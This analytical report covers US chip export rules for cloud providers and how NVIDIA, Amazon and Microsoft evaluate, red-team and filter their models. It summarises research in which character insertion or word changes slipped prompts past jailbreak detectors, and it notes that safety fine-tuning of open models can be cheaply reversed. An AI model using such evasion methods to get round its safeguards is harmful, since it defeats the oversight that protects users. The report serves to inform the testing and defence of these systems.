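The Act is close to passing but is not yet law. Scott first backed it and two related chip bills on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It includes all three bills, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, as Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport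 till Kina* (2026) explained the next day. The Act's final wording may differ from the March version.

### Whom a cloud has to identify

A location check would not flag a Chinese company that rented chips that were where they should be. BIS addressed this in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. This includes Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

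BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than a year to carry out 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The limit is enough for ordinary business use and modest research, but training a frontier model would take far more chips.

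A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting 500 H100s at each of ten sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds sites together if their operators have networked them to share work and data as a unified whole. This rule should stop the customer from training one model across all ten sites, but it may not stop them from running a separate copy of a finished model at each. If the sites belong to ten different cloud companies, each company might also be unaware of the other nine rentals.

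The duty to find out who the customers are continues after the sale, because the rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after delivery needs a licence, even if its present owner had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Johnson reports that BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. Cloud providers have to establish the customer's ultimate parent company, and whether the customer is using the machines itself or renting them to someone else. BIS had already asked Chinese buyers of NVIDIA's H200, whose export it began to consider case by case in January 2026, for similar checks. Those buyers must screen their remote users,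 and a notice in the Federal Register requires licence applicants to list users from eight places, including China and Russia.

NVIDIA has promised to apply the remote access rule worldwide and wants Congress to write it into law. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. A statute would give cloud providers a more secure legal basis for refusing customers, since BIS took the opposite view of rented computing for more than a decade and could change its position again.

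### Inferring the work without reading it

A cloud provider may need to know what its customers are doing as well as who they are. Stan reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose products or videos. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of GPUs for its recommendation system without a licence, but would need one to train a large language model.

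A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's computing without opening the customer's files. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use gives an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done. Other measurements help distinguish training a model from answering users' requests.

| What the cloud can measure | Training a large model | Answering requests |
|---|---|---|
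| Use of the chips | One large block for weeks | Rises and falls with demand |
| Power | High, with dips when the job pauses | Follows the number of users |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, with a burst after each step | Lighter, and mostly within small groups |
| Storage | Large saved copies at intervals | Weights read at the start, little written later |
| Traffic with the outside | Little | A steady flow of questions and answers |

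These patterns are only clues, and some work fits neither column. For example, developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding good results. The model generates a lot of text during this training, so part of the cluster looks as if it is serving users.

Distinguishing a recommendation system from a language model is even harder, because both involve heavy training. Recommendation systems usually look up entries in very large tables, which produces different traffic, but a customer could run both kinds of job on the same cluster or add useless traffic to disguise the work. A cloud provider that relied on these measurements alone would falsely accuse some customers and fail to catch some who were being dishonest.

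A cloud provider could settle more cases by reading the customer's code and data, but customers expect it not to. Confidential computing would prevent this, although the provider would still see the power use, the network traffic and the number of chips. Attestation may offer a compromise. An independent reviewer could confirm that the customer's program trains only a recommendation system, and attestation could then prove to the provider that its machines were running that program, without revealing the data. The reviewer would have to repeat the work whenever the program changed, which could be every day for a large social media company. The review might therefore have to cover only a small, fixed part of the software that limits what the rest can do.

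These checks also matter to American developers, because a list of who rents which chips, where and for how long would show a competitor how fast a developer was growing and perhaps when its next model was due. The cloud provider needs some of this information, and BIS may ask for it, but NVIDIA, which also sells models and invests in developers, doesn't need all of it. The developer's contract could let the cloud provider confirm to NVIDIA that it has checked who owns the developer, while reserving the developer's name and usage records for BIS.

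## Testing the vendor's own models and safety software

Some infrastructure vendors also train their own models, including NVIDIA (the open Nemotron family), Google (Gemini), Amazon (Nova) and Microsoft. Their staff therefore have to find out what a model can do and decide whether to release it. The vendors also supply testing tools and filters that other companies use on models the vendors did not help train.

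### How NVIDIA scores a model

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA decides how much scrutiny a model needs. While a model is still in design, its team rates it on three criteria, and the highest rating becomes its model risk (MR) score.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, or no intended industry | Object detection, recommendations, translation | Only answers requests | Engineers document test results |
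| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, farming | Text generation, visual reasoning | Agent that always acts the same way on the same input | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Agent whose actions can vary | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, or a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment; the head of the business unit approves |
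| MR5 | None listed | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Detailed assessment; an independent committee approves |

Ordinary safeguards don't lower the score. Software that helps a car detect other vehicles stays at MR3 even if it detects them perfectly and has a backup. This is a good rule, because the score determines who checks the safeguards. If a team could lower its score by adding a filter, it might avoid the review that would have tested the filter.

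NVIDIA places frontier models at MR5 because they can do many things that nobody listed in advance, some possibly harmful. A team can lower such a model to MR4 only by testing it under well-defined conditions and then technically preventing its use outside them.

In the detailed assessment, the team also scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

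Frequency is scored from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for harm that lasts longer, starts faster, or is harder to detect or predict. Safeguards lower this score. In an example from Simkin and colleagues, a model that attackers could use to spread disinformation starts with a hazard of 49. Blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and watermarking the output reduce it to 5.

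The formula can't produce 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. The example is only a template, so the error is harmless. With those three safeguards, the score can drop to 5 only if the prompt filter lowers the hazard's frequency rating from the highest to the lowest, which is a lot to expect of a filter.

A worse problem is that the formula measures severity by how long the harm lasts and how quickly it starts, but not by how many people it hurts. A hazard that permanently injures one person could get the same score as one that kills thousands.

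### Classifying Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA trained between December 2025 and April 2026, is a useful test of the scheme. NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*, describes it as a "frontier-scale" language model for demanding work such as running complex multi-step agents. It has 550 billion parameters and uses about 55 billion of them for each token.

- **Intended use:** The model is for general purposes, so it has no intended industry and rates MR1.
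- **Capabilities:** It writes code, reasons about science and uses tools. This is at least the "wide variety of distinct capabilities" of MR4. Since customers can adapt it to tasks that NVIDIA never considered, MR5 fits better.
- **Autonomy:** NVIDIA releases a file, and whoever deploys it decides how much an agent may do unsupervised. As NVIDIA promotes it for agents, MR3 seems the minimum.

The highest rating counts, so the model should be at MR5. NVIDIA can't bring it down to MR4, because it has no technical way to restrict a model that people run on their own machines.

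NVIDIA could reply that Nemotron 3 Ultra isn't a frontier model, which Simkin and colleagues define as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence. They wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA had none in development, and according to the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*, the model only matches other open models in accuracy. But the MR table doesn't require a model to beat its rivals, and a model that equals the world's most dangerous one should surely get the same review. NVIDIA now advertises "frontier accuracy" for Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027, so it should at least update the 2025 statement.

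NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published the model's MR score or said who approved its release. The difference between the top two levels matters because the head of a business unit has more reason than an independent committee to want the product to ship.

Simkin and colleagues consider their criteria a better guide to risk than the amount of computing used in training, and this model supports their view. NVIDIA trained it on about 20 trillion tokens before fine-tuning. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that training took 6.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

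### What other frameworks require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published policies, including NVIDIA's. A typical developer's framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The developer then tests for the capability and commits to stronger protections, or to holding back the model, if the model crosses the threshold.

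Amazon has a framework that sets risk thresholds for its models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* describes automated tests and manual probing for each type of risk, including studies of whether the model helps people with weapons-related work. Amazon gave prompts and answers to outside assessors, including METR, for a final judgement on whether the model stayed within the thresholds. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces agreements under which US and British government institutes help test its frontier models.

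NVIDIA's framework is less specific. Simkin and colleagues list four hazards for frontier models: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. They don't list a model escaping its operators' control, although their autonomy criterion partly covers it. They mention pausing development, restricting staff access to the weights and, as a last resort, withdrawing a model, but they don't specify a test result that would trigger any of these. Withdrawing an open model would also do little, since people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

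Some of the tests were still ideas in 2025. The paper includes WMDP, a set of questions that measures hazardous knowledge, but only suggests repurposing a chemistry benchmark to look for toxic compounds and a programming benchmark to look for malicious code.

The developers' own frameworks aren't very good either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published policies against principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the field is new, and partly because vague commitments leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word.

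A threshold also helps only if the company sticks to it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. NVIDIA never specified when it would pause, so it has no comparable commitment to retreat from.

### The published tests of Nemotron

NVIDIA is unusually open about how it makes its models. It releases Nemotron's weights, training recipes and much of the training data, and it publishes the settings for many of the capability tests on Nemotron 3 Ultra so that others can repeat them. According to the technical report, the model's reinforcement learning covered safety as well as reasoning, coding and agentic work.

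Simkin and colleagues say NVIDIA records its risk evaluations in model cards, so customers need the cards to be accurate. The published cards for Nemotron 3 Ultra contain small mistakes, which suggest that nobody read the cards closely before release. In one, NVIDIA gives April 2026 as the end of the model's development but May 2026 as the cutoff for some of its training data. In another, it describes a model with text-only input and output but lists the intended users as people working with "image content".

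NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a study of how much Nemotron 3 Ultra could help someone make a weapon or attack a network when it released the model. Outsiders can do one because the weights are public, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tests based on a list of risks it had drawn up with Microsoft. According to Techkoll's *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026), the list covers cybersecurity, privacy, content, bias and interaction between people and AI. The security company Gray Swan contributed a dozen tests, and another partner, Alice, contributed seven datasets built from real attacks.

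Scale AI, which sells data and training services, wrote tests for risks that had no public tests. Its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) explains that each test pairs a request the model should refuse with a similar one it should answer. In an example from the company's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), an analyst asks for a summary of public reporting on a chemical plant accident, and then for a way to cause one. The pairing is sensible because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

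Scale trained Nemotron further to make it safer in four areas, and found that each round took little computing and that the model kept its general ability. Scale sells this kind of training and wrote some of the tests, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the measurements. Nemotron is an open model, so if it takes little training to make it refuse dangerous requests, other people can probably undo that with little training.

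Refusal tests are therefore not enough to decide whether to release an open model. The developer also needs to know how much the model could help a criminal who had removed its refusals.

Independent comparisons have the same limitation but at least treat every company alike. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini and about a 51% chance against GPT.

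*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. That finding should worry NVIDIA, which promotes its open Nemotron models mainly for agents.

### The AI Red Team

NVIDIA's AI red team works in four phases: mapping the system, looking for ordinary software flaws, attacking the model itself and testing how people could abuse it. NVIDIA prefers to keep the skills for all four on one team rather than give each phase to a different group. For example, if an application runs whatever code its language model writes, a security engineer would notice that the code runs without restrictions, and a data scientist would know how to make the model write malicious code. Together they can show that a stranger could take over the server by typing a prompt.

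*AI Red Team*, NVIDIA's index of the team's articles, lists 15 from February 2025 to July 2026. Several deal with the danger of running code that a model has written. Others cover prompt injection through files that coding agents read, and ways to trick models that interpret images. The team usually advises isolating the agent and limiting its access, both of which NVIDIA's OpenShell does.

None of the 15 titles mentions Nemotron. The articles describe how other companies can defend their applications but don't report how NVIDIA's own models performed.

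In one article, the team argues that CVE identifiers should be given to flaws in software frameworks and applications, not to AI models. This makes sense for engineers, since a model's susceptibility to trick questions isn't patched the way a coding error is. But Simkin and colleagues plan to use NVIDIA's security bulletins to warn other developers of severe hazards in a model. Without an identifier, it would be hard for customers' software to match such a warning to the models they run.

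### Scanners, guardrails and filters

The tools that vendors give their customers work at different points.

| Tool | Where it sits | What it checks | Who has to act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner | Outside the live service, usually before release | Whether known attacks work on a model | The developer, by retraining the model or adding filters |
| NeMo Guardrails, from NVIDIA | Around the model, inside an application | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool use and answers | The company that builds the application |
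| Cloud content filters | In the cloud provider's model service | Prompts and answers, for harmful content and jailbreaks | The customer, by choosing how strict to be |

NVIDIA treats the garak scanner as a highest-priority check before releasing a model. Volunteers keep adding attacks to garak, and it can try far more of them than a person could. It can only find weaknesses that its attacks exploit, so NVIDIA also uses human testers.

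NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library works while people are using the model. In a bank's assistant, it could hide an account number in a customer's question, reject a document containing planted instructions, stop an improper use of a tool and remove personal details from the answer. Using several filters helps only if they make different mistakes. Two of its content filters are Meta's Llama Guard and NVIDIA's Aegis, which is a retrained version of Llama Guard, so a prompt that gets past one is more likely than usual to get past the other.

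A cloud provider may not have tested every model it offers. According to its *Safety evaluations transparency note*, Microsoft evaluates the models it sells directly but hasn't evaluated others on its platform, including Anthropic's. It tells customers to do their own tests of both.

Independent measurements of these tools are scarce. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms on 123 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025). The last two columns below apply its results to a service that gets 100,000 requests a day, including 100 attacks.

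| Platform | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 47 | About 100 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 9 | About 600 |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 8 | About 13,100 |

Platform 3 would stop one more attack a day than Platform 2 but frustrate about 12,500 more customers. It would look the best if vendors advertised only their catch rates. Palo Alto Networks sells competing products and the filters may have improved since the test, so a buyer should repeat it on its own traffic.

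Determined attackers do better than these figures suggest. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett et al., 2025) tested whether inserting unusual characters or changing words could get prompts past six detectors, including ones from Microsoft and NVIDIA. In some cases every attempt succeeded. Filters are still useful against careless or casual abuse, but these results don't justify giving a hazard NVIDIA's lowest frequency rating just because a filter is in place.

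### Why car safety methods don't carry over

NVIDIA uses much stricter methods for cars and robots. Its safety programme for them, Halos, covers chips and software and includes an inspection laboratory. It builds on functional safety standards, mainly ISO 26262 for cars.

Engineers start by listing hazards, such as a car braking hard on a motorway for no reason. They rate how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could regain control. For the most serious hazards, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. The engineers divide this allowed failure rate among the chip, the memory, the power supply and other parts, and add backups where a part would exceed its share. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day with a system that just met the target, there would be about four dangerous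 failures a year across all the cars.

Simkin and colleagues borrow from this approach. NVIDIA's teams match each design requirement with a test and describe the conditions in which a product should work. This suits a robot that moves parcels around one warehouse. It suits a general-purpose model poorly, for several reasons:

- Nobody can list all the hazards of a model that people use for everything from homework to network administration. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.
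- Hardware wears out at random, whereas an attacker searches for the one prompt that works and then uses it repeatedly. A low average failure rate offers little protection against that.
- Two power supplies seldom fail at the same moment, but two copies of a model tend to fail on the same prompt, so a second copy is a poor backup.
- Engineers can estimate a circuit's failure rate from those of its parts. A language model has no comparable parts, so its developer has to rely on testing the whole model.

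Testing alone can't show failure rates as low as the car industry's. If a model passes 30,000 random tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 similar requests. Showing a rate below one in 100 million would take about 300 million tests without a failure, and the result still wouldn't apply to an attacker's requests if they differed from those tested.

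Car makers have this problem too when they use neural networks to recognise pedestrians, and functional safety standards for hardware don't solve it. The method carries over best when a company limits the model to a narrow task, as NVIDIA requires before lowering a score from MR5 to MR4.

### Free tools from a company that sells computing

NVIDIA can distribute a safety tool more widely than almost anyone else because so many developers already use its software. A small company that can't afford a red team can run NVIDIA's garak for free. Garak also works on other companies' models, and its code is public, so critics can examine it.

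NVIDIA also profits when people use more computing. Simkin and colleagues recommend GPUs for thorough safety testing, which does need a lot of processing. Raising the confidence of an estimate from 50% to 95% takes about eight times as many tests for the same margin of error. But they also describe a way to use only as much computing as the required confidence demands. Filters also add to the computing needed to run a model. A filter with 4 billion parameters that read every token would add roughly 7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

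A larger concern is NVIDIA's commercial interest in open models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026), written for investors, calls NVIDIA's free dataset a loss leader for hardware sales. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that in July 2026 NVIDIA signed an open letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". NVIDIA therefore benefits if the tests it is helping to write show that open models are safe enough.

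The tests may still be good, and NVIDIA has accepted some outside checks. Microsoft helped define the risks, and Artificial Analysis applies parts of the list to both open and closed models. But NVIDIA can decide which results would stop a Nemotron release, or whether any would. Nemotron 4 Super isn't due until early 2027, so NVIDIA has time to publish the model's MR score, the tests for dangerous capabilities and the results that would delay its release.
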